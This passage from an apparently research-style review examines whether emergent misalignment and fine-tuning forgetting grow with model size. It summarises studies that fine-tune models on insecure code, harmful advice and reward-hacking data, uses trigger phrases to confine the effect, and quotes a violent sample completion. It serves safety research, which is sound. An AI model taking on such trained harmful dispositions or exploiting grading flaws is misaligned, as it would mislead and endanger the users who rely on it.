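Models can therefore learn a narrow solution. But Soligo and colleagues found that the general solution reaches a lower loss and is more robust to perturbation. The general direction also influences the model's behaviour on pretraining text more. They conclude that general misalignment is the more efficient and more stable solution, which would explain why ordinary training favours it. They add that experts in a pre-registered survey failed to predict emergent misalignment, so intuition is a poor guide to what training favours.

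A simple sketch suggests why the general solution might have these advantages. Let h be the model's activations, v a direction that makes answers harmful, and s the distance that training moves the activations along it. The two solutions are then

general: h + s·v

narrow: h + s·c(x)·v,

where c(x) is 1 if the prompt x is on the training topic and 0 otherwise. Every training prompt is on the topic, so c(x) is always 1 there and the narrow solution can at best fit the data equally well. If the network's estimate of c(x) sometimes falls short of 1, the narrow solution fits slightly worse. The network must also link its detection of the topic to the harmful direction, and a perturbation can break that link. Narrow data gives the model no reason to do this extra work, but a penalty for changing its answers on other topics would.

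Changing the learning schedule doesn't seem to be enough to produce a different solution. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) looked for one by trying different schedules on one narrow data set. They found no strong run with better broad alignment at a similar or lower training loss. This fits the findings of Soligo and colleagues, although such a search can miss solutions that exist.

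These results explain why narrow training spreads without requiring the model to infer anyone's intent, since the general solution may be easier to learn. They also don't require a persona, because a cluster of harmful features that overlap in meaning could provide the same shared direction. The effect of model size depends on how hard the narrow solution is to learn as models grow. If a larger model ties more of its behaviour to a single character, the general solution has a greater advantage, but if it already has an accurate and accessible c(x), the narrow solution becomes easier to learn.

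### Why a larger model might confine the lesson

Suppose we add a third Assistant to the Bayesian illustration, a local one (L) who behaves badly on the training topic and well everywhere else. L and B give the same answers on the training data, so the likelihood ratio between them is 1. However much narrow data we add, their relative odds stay where pretraining and later training left them.

Including L can change the outcome a great deal. Suppose the prior odds against the good Assistant are 0.001 for B, as before, and 0.01 for L, and that training supplies 10 nats of evidence. The final odds of B, L and G are then 22 to 220 to 1. The probability that the model has a bad character is 99.6% on the training topic but only 9% on other topics. Without L, it was 96% on every topic.

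A larger model would therefore spread the lesson less if it gave more prior weight to characters whose conduct depends on the situation. Real people are often like this, and a model that has learned finer distinctions between situations may represent such people better. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on well-behaved answers led models to misbehave in a similar-looking context where the same behaviour was wrong. Before the fine-tuning, the models already represented questions from the two contexts in very similar ways. A model that distinguished the contexts more clearly should make this mistake less often, but the experiment doesn't establish that larger models distinguish them more clearly.

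Better detection of bad intent raises the odds of B and L together, so it increases bad behaviour both on the training topic and elsewhere. Comparing a small and a large model at the same in-domain misalignment rate should therefore remove this advantage of the larger model, and bad behaviour should spread to other topics equally in both. This would not hold if the larger model were better at telling malice from incompetence. Malicious and incompetent programmers both write insecure code, but only the malicious ones have a reason to give harmful advice on other topics, such as recommending a contract killing.

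In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) found a pattern close to equal spread. They fine-tuned five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters to give unsafe advice on one topic, then measured how often the models gave unsafe answers on that topic and on others. They converted each rate with the probit function, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. For a given pair of topics, the results from different models then lay close to a single straight line. We would expect this if the models differed mainly in how much they learned rather than in how far the lesson spread. But some models departed from the line, and 7 to 14 billion parameters is too narrow a range to show much about the effect of size.

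### The Persona Hierarchy Model

In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) propose that a model has a default persona, which is the helpful assistant it plays without special instructions. It also has local personas, which it adopts when a system prompt (an instruction placed before the conversation) calls for them. The default persona influences behaviour under all the local ones. If the training context evokes a persona close to the default, fine-tuning changes this shared part and what the model learns spreads to other contexts, whereas with a more distant persona it mostly stays in the training context.

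The team tested this on Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B with four behaviours: mentioning goblins, reasoning briefly, confirming a user's wrong answer to an arithmetic problem, and writing code that passes only the tests shown in the prompt. They trained each behaviour separately under 15 system prompts, which produced 120 fine-tuned models. For each one, they calculated the narrowness of the lesson:

narrowness = rate under the training prompt − average rate under other prompts.

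A model that mentions goblins in 60% of answers under its training prompt and in 5% under other prompts has a narrowness of 55 percentage points.

To measure the distance between personas before training, the researchers ran 10,000 web texts through the model under each system prompt, averaged its activations, and took the cosine distance between each average and the default prompt's average. Lessons were narrower when the training prompt was further from the default. The correlation, averaged over the four behaviours, was 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B.

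They also changed the distance directly. First they trained a model to answer under a "playful mentor" prompt the way it answers by default, which cut the distance from 0.0221 to 0.0014. Then they trained it to cheat on coding tests under the mentor prompt. The model cheated just as often under other prompts, with a narrowness of −0.1 points, compared with 18.5 without the first step.

A KL penalty had the opposite effect, reducing the spread of a new behaviour to other prompts. Zhao and colleagues used it to hold a model to its original answers under the default prompt while it learned a new behaviour under another. Without the penalty, Qwen3-4B mentioned goblins in 56.0% of answers under a generic helpful-assistant prompt and in 39.4% under other prompts. With the penalty, the figures were 61.0% and 4.5%. In the Bayesian illustration, the penalty works like good answers from outside the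 training context, which count against B but not L.

One of their experiments is much closer to the usual test for emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 6,000 conversations of risky financial advice, always with the same trigger phrase as the system prompt, and then asked it general questions unrelated to finance. When the trigger was a session number, the model gave misaligned answers 57.1% of the time with the trigger and 48.8% without it. When the trigger was an instruction to be a homunculus, an artificial being made by alchemy, the rates were 67.0% and 27.7%. Both triggers identified the training context perfectly, but the homunculus trigger confined the misalignment better than the session number. With the KL penalty, the rate without the trigger fell below 5% for all four triggers tested.

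This is good evidence that the training context affects how far a lesson spreads, but it doesn't show that personas are the reason. Training on one example affects another only to the extent that both feed similar activations into a weight matrix, as the interference calculation showed. A system prompt that moves the activations far from their defaults should therefore limit how far the lesson spreads, whether or not those activations represent a character. The playful-mentor experiment is ambiguous in the same way, because training the model to answer as it would by default brings both the persona and the activations closer to the default.

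The two models also come from different families, so comparing them gives only weak evidence about the effect of size. To use the theory to predict that effect, we would need to know whether local personas differ more from the default persona in larger models. If they do, the effects of training under unusual prompts should spread less as models grow. The effects of training under the default prompt could still spread widely, because that training changes the shared persona directly.

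### Predictions for each measurement

The persona account predicts little about ordinary forgetting, since knowledge of history isn't a character trait. But a change of persona can look like forgetting. If a model's new persona leads it to say that the United States has 38 states, it would lose a mark on a knowledge test, though it may still retain the right number. If larger models play characters more faithfully, this apparent forgetting could even increase with size.

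Prompting experiments separate the capacity and persona explanations more clearly, because a prompt can't overwrite anything stored in the parameters. In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) put eight harmful answers into a model's prompt, either as examples of how the assistant replies or as documents to consult. In Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, the misalignment rate on a broad set of questions was 30 to 32 percentage points higher when the answers appeared as the assistant's own than when they appeared as documents. We would expect this if the model was inferring its character from the examples.

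However, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 showed no such effect, and the researchers note that ordinary instruction-following could also explain the result in Gemini. The values in the Bayesian illustration are also too small to produce the Gemini result. To overcome prior odds of 0.001, eight examples would have to supply about 0.86 nats each, 86 times the highest value in the table. If the same kind of inference explains the result, an example in the prompt must provide far more evidence than one in the training data.

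The table sets out what each account predicts as models grow. For the capacity account, it assumes that the interference comes from random crowding.

| Measurement | Capacity account | Persona account | Outcomes both allow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forgetting | Falls, or levels off if active features grow as fast as width | No firm prediction; apparent forgetting may rise if a new character hides knowledge | A fall or no trend |
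| Broad misalignment after the same training | Falls, or levels off for the same reason | Rises if larger models detect intent better; falls if they separate contexts better or start with a more firmly good character; flat if there is enough data to change every model | A fall or no trend |
| Spread at equal in-domain learning | Falls, or levels off for the same reason | Unchanged if only intent detection improves; rises if larger models better distinguish malice from incompetence; falls if they separate contexts better | A fall or no trend |
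| Effects without weight changes | None, because no parameters change | Possible at any size; rise if larger models infer more from the prompt | No effect |

A falling misalignment rate is therefore weak evidence for the capacity account, because the persona account allows it too. A rising rate counts against random crowding but doesn't by itself establish a shared persona. The persona account can explain a trend in either direction after the fact, which is a weakness. To make it testable, researchers would have to measure how well each model detects intent and separates contexts, then predict its misalignment rate before fine-tuning it.

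Both mechanisms can also operate in the same model. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* proposes that fine-tuning on harmful data moves the Assistant towards a darker character and also damages the model's ability to keep characters distinct. Models from four families played 100 different people and answered the same moral questionnaire ten times in each role. A measure of how consistent their answers were across repeats fell by 75% on average after insecure-code training, and by 60% after secure-code training. Much of this instability therefore came with either kind of fine-tuning, as we would expect from the capacity account, but the harmful content added to it. The models showed no detectable loss on a general knowledge test, so the damage was not a uniform loss of ability.

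If damage of this kind shrinks with model size while the change of character grows, the two trends could partly cancel. A comparison across sizes that measured only the misalignment rate might then show no trend, even though both mechanisms depended strongly on size.

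## Experiments on forgetting across model sizes

Larger models usually forget less than smaller ones after the same fine-tuning, as the capacity account predicts. The evidence is clearest for small models fine-tuned on plain text. Among released models with billions of parameters, forgetting falls less steeply with size, and for some skills it does not fall consistently. The best-known finding that larger models forget more is largely a result of how the researchers scored forgetting.

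### Small models fine-tuned on plain text

Bethune and colleagues ran the most controlled of these size sweeps. They trained five GPT-2-type models, with 41 million to 1.27 billion parameters, on the same collection of web text. Each model was trained on roughly 100 tokens per parameter, so the larger models also got more text, which is a possible confound. They then fine-tuned all of each model's parameters on text from 12 domains, such as scientific papers, emails and computer code. The fine-tuning used ordinary next-token prediction, without instructions or example answers.

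The amount of fine-tuning text ranged from 300,000 to 30 million tokens, and old pretraining text made up between 0 and 5% of the training mix. Five model sizes, five amounts of data, five mixtures and 12 domains gave 1,500 runs. The researchers measured forgetting at the point where the model's loss on unseen text from the new domain was lowest, after which the model was only memorising its training text.

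One formula describes how much the loss on pretraining text rose:

rise in loss = A · D^β / ((1 + Bp) · N)^α + E,

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of distinct fine-tuning tokens, and p is the share of pretraining text in the mix. The researchers estimated the other five quantities separately for each domain. A larger α means that forgetting falls faster with model size, and a larger β means that it grows faster with the amount of fine-tuning data.

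For scientific papers from arXiv, A is 1,523, α is 0.74, β is 0.30 and E is 0.06. If a model trains on 3 million tokens of these papers with no pretraining text mixed in, D^β is about 87.7 and A·D^β is about 133,600. N^α is about 430,000 for the smallest model, which makes the first term 0.31, and about 5.46 million for the largest, which makes it 0.024. The table applies the formula to all five models.

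| Parameters | Term that depends on size | Total rise in loss, including E |
|---|---|---|
| 41 million | 0.311 | 0.371 |
| 109 million | 0.151 | 0.211 |
| 334 million | 0.066 | 0.126 |
| 665 million | 0.040 | 0.100 |
| 1.27 billion | 0.024 | 0.084 |

A 31-fold increase in size cuts the first term by a factor of 12.7 but the total by a factor of only 4.4, because E stays the same. Bethune and colleagues attribute E to restarting training. Pretraining ends with very small steps, which lower the loss a little further. Fine-tuning starts again with larger steps, which undo some of that gain even if the model trains only on its pretraining text. E is 0.05 or 0.06 in all 12 domains, so it probably depends little on what the model learns.

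The benefit of size varies between domains. With the same 3 million tokens, the formula's first term falls from 0.64 in the smallest model to 0.05 in the largest for mathematics problems, which look very different from the pretraining text. For a collection of web pages, it falls from 0.08 to 0.03. Web pages resemble the pretraining text, so the small model forgot less when trained on them.

The formula fits well, with an average error of 0.49%. When the researchers estimated it from only the three smaller models and at most 3 million fine-tuning tokens, it still predicted the results of the two larger models on more data to within 0.83%. But these errors are percentages of the whole loss, and forgetting is a small part of it. If the loss is about 3, an error of 0.83% is 0.025, which is as large as the size-dependent term for the largest model. The sweep is therefore better evidence for a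 steep fall in forgetting among the smaller models than for the exact rate among the larger ones.

The fine-tuning learning rate also differed between models. Bethune and colleagues set it to one thirtieth of each model's highest pretraining rate, which was 0.001 for the three smaller models and 0.0003 for the two larger ones. The larger models may have forgotten less partly because they took smaller steps. But step size can't explain the drop from 0.311 to 0.066 among the three smaller models, because they shared a learning rate.

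The result agrees with earlier work on smaller networks. In *Effect of Scale on Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks* (2022), Ramasesh, Lewkowycz and Dyer tested image and language networks with up to about 100 million parameters. They found that pretrained networks resisted forgetting much better than networks trained from scratch, and that this resistance improved with the size of both the model and the pretraining data. They recommended scale and varied pretraining data as ways to reduce forgetting. *Wide Neural Networks Forget Less Catastrophically* (2022) reported that width had a surprisingly large effect on forgetting.

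*The Importance of Being Lazy* (2025) gives a more cautious account of this literature. Adding parameters provably reduces forgetting in linear regression, but the evidence on practical networks is mixed, and in one earlier experiment longer training removed the benefit of size. The paper's own results suggest that the effect of size depends heavily on whether the network learns new features during training. A plausible reason is that a network that rewrites its old features may lose the protection of extra width.

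### What a little old text reveals about room

The experiments with mixed data complicate Bethune and colleagues' idea that small models must divide their capacity between tasks. When pretraining text made up 1% of the training mix, forgetting nearly stopped and the loss on the new domain hardly changed.

The formula expresses this as an increase in effective size. For arXiv papers, B is 544, so a 1% share of old text makes 1 + Bp equal to 6.44. The smallest model then forgets as little as a model 6.4 times its size would without the old text, and the formula's first term falls from 0.31 to 0.08. For mathematics problems, where B is 9,135, a 1% share has the same effect as a 92-fold increase in size. The amount of old text is small, and in one run the model had trained on only about 600,000 tokens of it when its loss on the new domain was lowest.

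A model with 41 million parameters therefore had room for the new domain and for most of what it knew before. Ordinary fine-tuning changed parameters that the old knowledge also used, and nothing in the training pushed the model to preserve that knowledge. This fits the part of the capacity account that says functions sharing parameters can interfere with each other. It counts against the simpler idea that a small model is full and must delete something to learn anything new.

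### When larger models seem to forget more

Luo, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models*, reported that forgetting grew with model size between 1 and 7 billion parameters. They used four sizes of BLOOMZ, a family of open multilingual models that already followed instructions. They trained each model on five writing tasks in a row, such as simplifying text, replying with empathy and writing headlines. After each task, they tested the model's general knowledge, reasoning and reading comprehension.

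Their forgetting score is the average, over the five stages of training, of

(score before − score after) / score before.

When all the models end up guessing, dividing by the score before training gives a larger relative fall to models that started with higher scores. The knowledge test was mostly multiple choice with four options, so a model that guesses gets about 25%. Every BLOOMZ model finished within 1.2 points of 25%. The last column of the table shows what the relative fall would be if each model had dropped from its actual starting score to exactly 25%.

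| BLOOMZ model | Knowledge score before | Knowledge score after | Reported forgetting | Relative fall if the final score were 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 billion | 27.2% | 23.8% | 9.5% | 8.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 28.7% | 24.5% | 10.7% | 13.0% |
| 3 billion | 30.0% | 24.3% | 14.6% | 16.8% |
| 7.1 billion | 33.1% | 25.6% | 18.4% | 24.4% |

Differences in starting scores alone would make forgetting increase with model size, and more steeply than Luo and colleagues reported. The smallest model started only 2 points above guessing and the largest started 8 points above, so the largest had more to lose. Luo and colleagues give the larger models' higher starting scores as a likely explanation. The models lost essentially all the knowledge this test could detect, so the result can't show which of them would have kept more after milder training.

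The reading comprehension test is more informative because the models stayed above the guessing rate. It also has four options, so we can subtract 25 points for guessing from each score and calculate the share of the remainder that each model lost. The smallest model lost 81%, the next two lost 71% and 73%, and the largest lost 66%. The published forgetting scores for the same test rise with size, from 18% to about 27%. As a share of what each model could lose, forgetting falls slightly with size, although four models trained on one sequence of tasks are weak evidence of a trend.

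Starting scores don't fully explain the experiment's results. The researchers also trained two sizes of mT0, a related family with a different architecture. On the knowledge test, the 3.7-billion-parameter model fell from 31.0% to 20.1%, ending below the 1.2-billion-parameter model, which fell from 26.8% to 22.5%. A model that had only lost its knowledge would guess and score about 25%, so the larger model's lower score suggests that the training also gave it a habit that led to wrong answers, such as favoring one of the options.

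Earlier training sometimes affected forgetting more than model size did. LLaMA and Alpaca both have 7 billion parameters, and Alpaca is LLaMA after further training on varied instructions. LLaMA's forgetting score for knowledge was 34.6% and Alpaca's was 18.1%, although Alpaca started with slightly higher knowledge performance. This 16.5-point gap in forgetting is almost twice the difference between the smallest and largest BLOOMZ models.

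Kalajdzievski (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting When Fine-Tuning Large Language Models*, found that forgetting increases with the number of parameters fine-tuned. This does not support Luo and colleagues' result, because every experiment used the same model, the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Meta's Llama 2. The experiments varied the rank of its LoRA matrices from 8 to 256, so the highest rank trained 32 times as many parameters as the lowest. Raising the rank allows fine-tuning to change the model more, but does not add room to store what the model learned before fine-tuning.

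Forgetting in these runs depended mainly on how well the model had fitted the new data. Kalajdzievski measured it as the mismatch between the predictions of the original and fine-tuned models on Wikipedia text. For one data set of instructions and answers, the results lay close to the line

forgetting = 2.05 − 1.73 × fine-tuning loss,

whatever the rank. A run that reached a fine-tuning loss 0.1 lower forgot about 0.17 more. Forgetting affected safety as well as knowledge. Of 50 harmful requests, the original model refused 32, and the version trained on this data refused 16.

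Kalajdzievski suggests that larger models forget more because they fit the new data better. This doesn't follow from experiments on a single model, and the results of Bethune and colleagues are evidence against it. They fitted a similar formula to the loss on the new domain. With 3 million tokens of arXiv papers, the formula gives a loss of 2.39 for their smallest model and 1.91 for their largest, and the largest also forgot least. The largest model was probably already better at such papers before fine-tuning, so its lower final loss doesn't mean that it learned more. But the results do show that a larger model can fit the new data better without forgetting more.

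### Released models with 3 to 32 billion parameters

Harmon and colleagues provide most of the evidence on larger models. They compared published models before and after further training, using their guess-corrected count of newly wrong answers. They also calculated the most that each model could forget, which is the share of questions it answered correctly before training, corrected for guessing. Using this maximum can avoid the problem with starting scores.

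The table covers four kinds of training applied to Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models. In each cell, the first figure is the percentage of questions forgotten. Dividing that percentage by the ceiling gives the second figure, which is roughly the share of its earlier knowledge that the model lost.

| Training | 3 billion | 7 billion | 14 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General instruction tuning | 8.5 / 16.9% | 8.2 / 14.0% | 8.0 / 11.5% | 6.7 / 9.3% |
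| Continued pretraining on code | 6.8 / 13.4% | 7.6 / 12.6% | 8.0 / 11.1% | 6.4 / 8.6% |
| Instruction tuning of the code models | 13.0 / 27.0% | 10.9 / 18.9% | 8.9 / 13.4% | 8.4 / 11.6% |
| Brief training on reasoning examples | not tested | 7.7 / 12.4% | 5.3 / 7.4% | 3.9 / 5.2% |

The raw forgetting figures for continued pretraining on code rise up to 14 billion parameters and then fall. But the larger models knew more, so they had more to forget. As a share of earlier knowledge, forgetting falls with each increase in model size in all four rows. The last row is closest to a controlled size sweep, because a research group applied one small set of reasoning examples to three sizes of the same model. In the other rows, the developers chose the data and settings and could have treated the sizes differently.

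Some subjects were exceptions to the average trend. During general instruction tuning, the smallest model lost 13% of its earlier knowledge in subjects such as history, law and geography, while the largest lost 6.5%. Losses in science and technology followed nearly the same pattern. The capacity account's prediction is most reliable for unrelated knowledge of this kind.

But in a category labelled "knowledge", the loss rose from 14% in the smallest model to 30% in the 14-billion-parameter model, then fell to 22%. The label is misleading, because the category combines trivia with counting objects and answering questions about short stories. A "culture" category, made up of two tests on sports and film recommendations, shows no clear trend either. Each category has so few tests that these exceptions may reflect peculiarities of the tests more than a kind of knowledge that larger models retain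 no better than smaller ones.

Some apparent forgetting also comes from the format of the answers. Harmon and colleagues found that a code model might answer a question about a US president and then continue with a program, so the scoring software had trouble finding the answer. Much of the apparent forgetting disappeared when they gave the models worked examples of the expected format. If larger models recover the right format more easily, part of the decline in forgetting with size could come from better formatting rather than better preserved knowledge.

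Forgetting showed no clear pattern when developers trained instruction-following models on large amounts of reasoning data. OpenThinker-7B forgot 12.6% of the questions and OpenThinker3-7B forgot 8.4%, although the two models have the same size and starting point and differ in their training data. INTELLECT-2, with 32 billion parameters, forgot only 1.3%, but it also gained almost nothing on the mathematics tests it was trained for. Harmon and colleagues suspect that the training had barely changed it.

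### Skills that conflict with the new training

Liu and Niehues (2025), in *Conditions for Catastrophic Forgetting in Multilingual Translation*, fine-tuned models to translate between some pairs of languages and tested them on others. They compared two specialised translation models with 0.2 and 0.6 billion parameters, and two Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 7 billion. In both comparisons, the larger model forgot less. But forgetting grew as they raised the amount of data from 12,000 to 1.2 million sentences per language pair, which fits the positive β in Bethune and colleagues' formula.

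The researchers trained the two translation models at the same learning rate, but for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model they cut the rate to a fifth of the smaller model's because training was unstable. The lower rate alone could have reduced forgetting. A LoRA version of the 7-billion-parameter model kept the higher rate and forgot roughly as much as the fully fine-tuned one. This makes the lower rate less of a concern, but the check is imperfect because LoRA restricts what training can change.

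The largest model in the experiment, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, had the most trouble translating directly between languages other than English. Liu and Niehues trained it to translate between English and five other languages, including German and Czech, then asked it to translate between those five. Every German sentence in the training data had an English translation, so the model had learned to answer German with English. Before training, 85% of its translations between the five languages were in the requested language, and afterwards only 22% were.

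Lack of capacity can't explain the forgetting, because the same model could hold both skills. When the researchers wrote the training instructions in the target language, the figure after training was 82%, and these translations were better than before fine-tuning. With English instructions, the model had learned a rule that contradicted an old skill, and its size did not prevent this.

Liu and Niehues found a similar effect in a small model. They trained the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on the same data in two formats, naming the target language either in an ordinary instruction or with a special code. They then tested translation from English into Indonesian, a language absent from the training data. Training with ordinary instructions raised the model's score on a standard quality scale from 71.6 to 80.9, while training with codes raised it only to 72.1.

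Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026), in *CapTrack*, tested a much wider range of skills and habits. They define forgetting as any harmful drift in a model's behaviour, including changes in how fully it answers or how often it refuses. They used the same settings to train seven Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, with 4 to 80 billion parameters, on a mixture of general and legal or medical data. Across all capabilities, they found no consistent relationship between forgetting and model size.

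Size did matter for some capabilities. Smaller models lost more of their ability to cite sources correctly, and small and medium models lost more in mathematics, in how completely they answered questions, and in their willingness to attempt requests with missing details. Losses in programming, reasoning and performance in different languages did not clearly depend on size. The size trends that Thede and colleagues describe are all in the direction the capacity account predicts, but many capabilities show no trend.

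Large differences between model families may have hidden moderate effects of size, because each family included so few sizes. After training on instructions and answers from the legal data, Llama models lost 29% of their performance across languages, while Gemma models were largely unaffected. On requests with missing details, Gemma models became 55% less likely to comply and Llama models 17.5% less likely, while Qwen models hardly changed.

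It is also unclear how to rank Qwen3-Next by size. It has 80 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion for each token, so it is the largest of the seven models by total parameters and the smallest by active parameters. The total is probably the better guide to how much a model can store, but interference between two tasks depends on how often they use the same parameters, which neither figure measures.

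After legal training, Qwen3-Next's scores for factual knowledge and instruction-following rose slightly, but its performance across languages fell by 16%. A test of factual knowledge alone would not have detected any forgetting in this large model.

Some of the changes that Thede and colleagues count as forgetting are probably things the models learned. After instruction training on the legal data, answers from Gemma and Llama models became more than a third shorter. If the training answers were shorter than the models' usual ones, the models had learned the new style. Under the capacity account, there is no reason to expect this change to be smaller in a larger model, which could even learn the style more thoroughly.

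### How far the capacity prediction extends

The prediction holds up well for knowledge unrelated to the new task. It also holds beyond small models trained on plain text, since Qwen2.5 models with up to 32 billion parameters lost a smaller share of their earlier knowledge as size increased. But the benefit of size looks weaker in the Qwen2.5 models. The share they lost in general instruction tuning fell by a factor of 1.8 between 3 and 32 billion parameters, a roughly tenfold increase in size. With the α of 0.74 that Bethune and colleagues found for arXiv papers, a tenfold increase would cut the size-dependent term by a factor of 5.5.

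One figure is a rise in loss and the other is a share of test questions, so the gap between them is only suggestive. Part of it could come from an effect that doesn't depend on model size, like E in the formula. Some could come from conflicts between old and new skills, which are more likely when a model learns how to answer people than when it reads more text. Some could also come from wider models having more active features. None of these experiments separates the three possibilities.

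The proposed mechanism also has little direct evidence in large language models. In smaller pretrained networks, Ramasesh and colleagues found that the representations of different classes came closer to right angles as the networks grew, which fits the capacity account. The later studies of language models described here report losses and test scores, but not how much the features or gradients of the old and new tasks overlapped. Larger models might forget less for another reason. For example, Luo and colleagues suggest that models larger than those they tested may need smaller parameter changes to learn the same task. A better experiment would fine-tune models from one family, ranging from 1 billion to 100 billion parameters, on the same data, record how much each model's parameters changed, and test unrelated knowledge separately from skills that conflict with the new task.

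This distinction affects what the results imply for emergent misalignment. The persona account makes no firm prediction about ordinary forgetting, so the decline in forgetting with size isn't evidence against it. Proponents of the capacity account can't simply assume that misalignment also declines with size, because training a model to give users insecure code without warning them works directly against its earlier training to be helpful. This is more like teaching Llama 3 to answer German with English than like the accidental loss of facts about history, and the translation results give little reason to expect size alone to prevent that kind of damage.

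## Experiments on emergent misalignment across model sizes

Larger models usually forget less after fine-tuning, but they don't clearly show less emergent misalignment. Several studies report that larger models are more affected, though the strongest evidence comes from a few models with about 200 billion parameters or more. Between 4 and 120 billion parameters, size poorly predicts how far the effects of training on narrow bad examples spread.

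### The claim that larger models are more susceptible

In the supplement to their *Nature* paper of January 2026, Betley and colleagues claim that emergent misalignment is consistently stronger in larger and more capable models. Their evidence comes mainly from OpenAI's models. After training on insecure code, GPT-4.1 gave more misaligned answers than GPT-4o or the smaller GPT-4.1-mini. GPT-4o-mini gave almost none, and the older GPT-3.5 gave very few. In the main paper, they report misaligned answer rates of about 20% for GPT-4o and 50% for GPT-4.1.

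OpenAI hasn't published the sizes of these models. Each mini model is presumably smaller than its full version. GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 came out in that order, so comparisons between generations mix any difference in size with every other change OpenAI made.

The claim came from an argument about the word "emergent". In the journal's peer review file for *Training LLMs on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026), a referee objected that the word has a different meaning in the study of complex systems. Betley's team first replied that other papers had already adopted the name. In a second reply, they cited a common machine learning definition, under which an ability is emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. They compiled the size comparisons to show that the effect fits this definition. The comparisons therefore come from separate projects, not a planned size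 sweep.

Betley and colleagues add that inferring a malicious intention from training data takes fairly advanced reasoning, which would be surprising in a weak model. On the persona account, this is why misalignment should rise with model size. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, which they cite, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters on narrow sets of harmful advice. Misalignment rose with size in the Qwen and Llama families but not in Gemma. The Gemma exception appears in the main *Nature* paper but not in the supplement. But according to Betley's team, every model tested showed the effect, including the one with 0.5 billion parameters, so either a very small model can infer bad intent or the effect doesn't require that inference.

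The supplement also cites two comparisons of Qwen3-8B with Qwen3-32B. In *Thought Crime*, Chua, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on subtly harmful medical, legal and security advice. Later summaries of their results differ. Schreiber and Goldstein give a misalignment rate of about 42% for the 32B model after medical training and 0 to 9% for the 8B model, while the peer review file gives 18% for the 32B model. The 42% and 18% figures may come from different sets of questions. Both are higher than the smaller model's rate, but the difference could be anywhere from about 9 to 42 percentage points.

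The training data mattered at least as much as model size. According to the peer review file, Qwen3-32B showed emergent misalignment at a rate of 14% after training on bad security advice and 5% after bad legal advice. Schreiber and Goldstein report that the same model showed none after training on insecure code. GPT-4.1's rates were between 40% and 51% on all four kinds of data.

The other comparison is weaker. Taylor, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *School of Reward Hacks*, trained models to exploit flaws in how their work was graded. They reported more misalignment in Qwen3-32B than in Qwen3-8B, but Schreiber and Goldstein describe the effect as weak or absent in both.

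The near absence of misalignment in OpenAI's smaller models also depends on the form of the question. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned eight copies each of GPT-4o-mini and GPT-3.5 on insecure code. Asking for answers as Python strings, which raised misalignment in GPT-4o, also produced it in smaller models that had shown none on the original questions. The smaller models had evidently learned something harmful, but it appeared mainly in contexts resembling the training data. Larger models may apply what they learned more broadly, or the smaller models may have learned it less well and so needed a stronger cue.

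### Thirteen models from 4 to 671 billion parameters

In a much broader comparison, Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned GPT-4o and 12 open models from the Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek and GPT-OSS families. They trained one version of each model on insecure code and another on secure code. For the open models, they used LoRA and made one pass through 5,400 coding examples in 43 steps, then repeated the experiments with a second random seed.

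Each model then completed 240 unfinished sentences, 30 in each of eight categories, such as deception, power seeking and self-preservation. Unlike questions, unfinished sentences also work with base models, which haven't been trained as assistants. One of the sentences was about what the speaker would do if someone betrayed their trust. In the completion from the secure-code version of DeepSeek-V3.1, the speaker ended the friendship, while in the one from the insecure-code version, the speaker hunted the person down with a gun.

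Each model completed every sentence three times, and a judge model scored the 720 completions from 0 to 10 for alignment. Schreiber and Goldstein's measure of emergent misalignment is the gap

average score after secure code − average score after insecure code.

A positive gap means the insecure code did more harm than the secure code. The subtraction removes damage that any fine-tuning on code would cause, which matters because some models also became less aligned after learning secure code.

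The table gives the gaps for all 13 models, with sizes in billions of parameters. An asterisk marks a statistically significant gap (p below 0.05). The active-parameter figures come from the models' developers, and the size of GPT-4o is an outside estimate.

| Model | Total | Active | First seed | Second seed | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 4 | 4 | −0.28 | 0.28 | 0.00 |
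| Llama-3.1-8B (base) | 8 | 8 | 0.07 | missing | 0.07 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 8 | 8 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 20 | 3.6 | −1.46 | −0.48 | −0.97 |
| Qwen3-30B (base) | 30 | 3 | 0.34 | 1.00* | 0.67 |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 30 | 3 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| Llama-3.1-70B (base) | 70 | 70 | 0.99 | 2.06* | 1.53 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 70 | 70 | 0.33 | −0.37* | −0.02 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 120 | 5 | 0.11 | 0.35 | 0.23 |
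| GPT-4o | about 200 | unknown | – | – | 2.38 |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 | 22 | 1.02* | 1.21* | 1.12 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 (base) | 671 | 37 | 1.34 | 2.29* | 1.82 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 | 37 | 3.06* | 4.42* | 3.74 |

Schreiber and Goldstein report a correlation of 0.67 between total parameters and the gap (p = 0.012). But only two of the 12 open models, Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V3.1, had a significant positive gap with both seeds, and three more had one with a single seed. They suggest that a model needs some minimum capacity, perhaps around 200 billion parameters, before the effect appears reliably.

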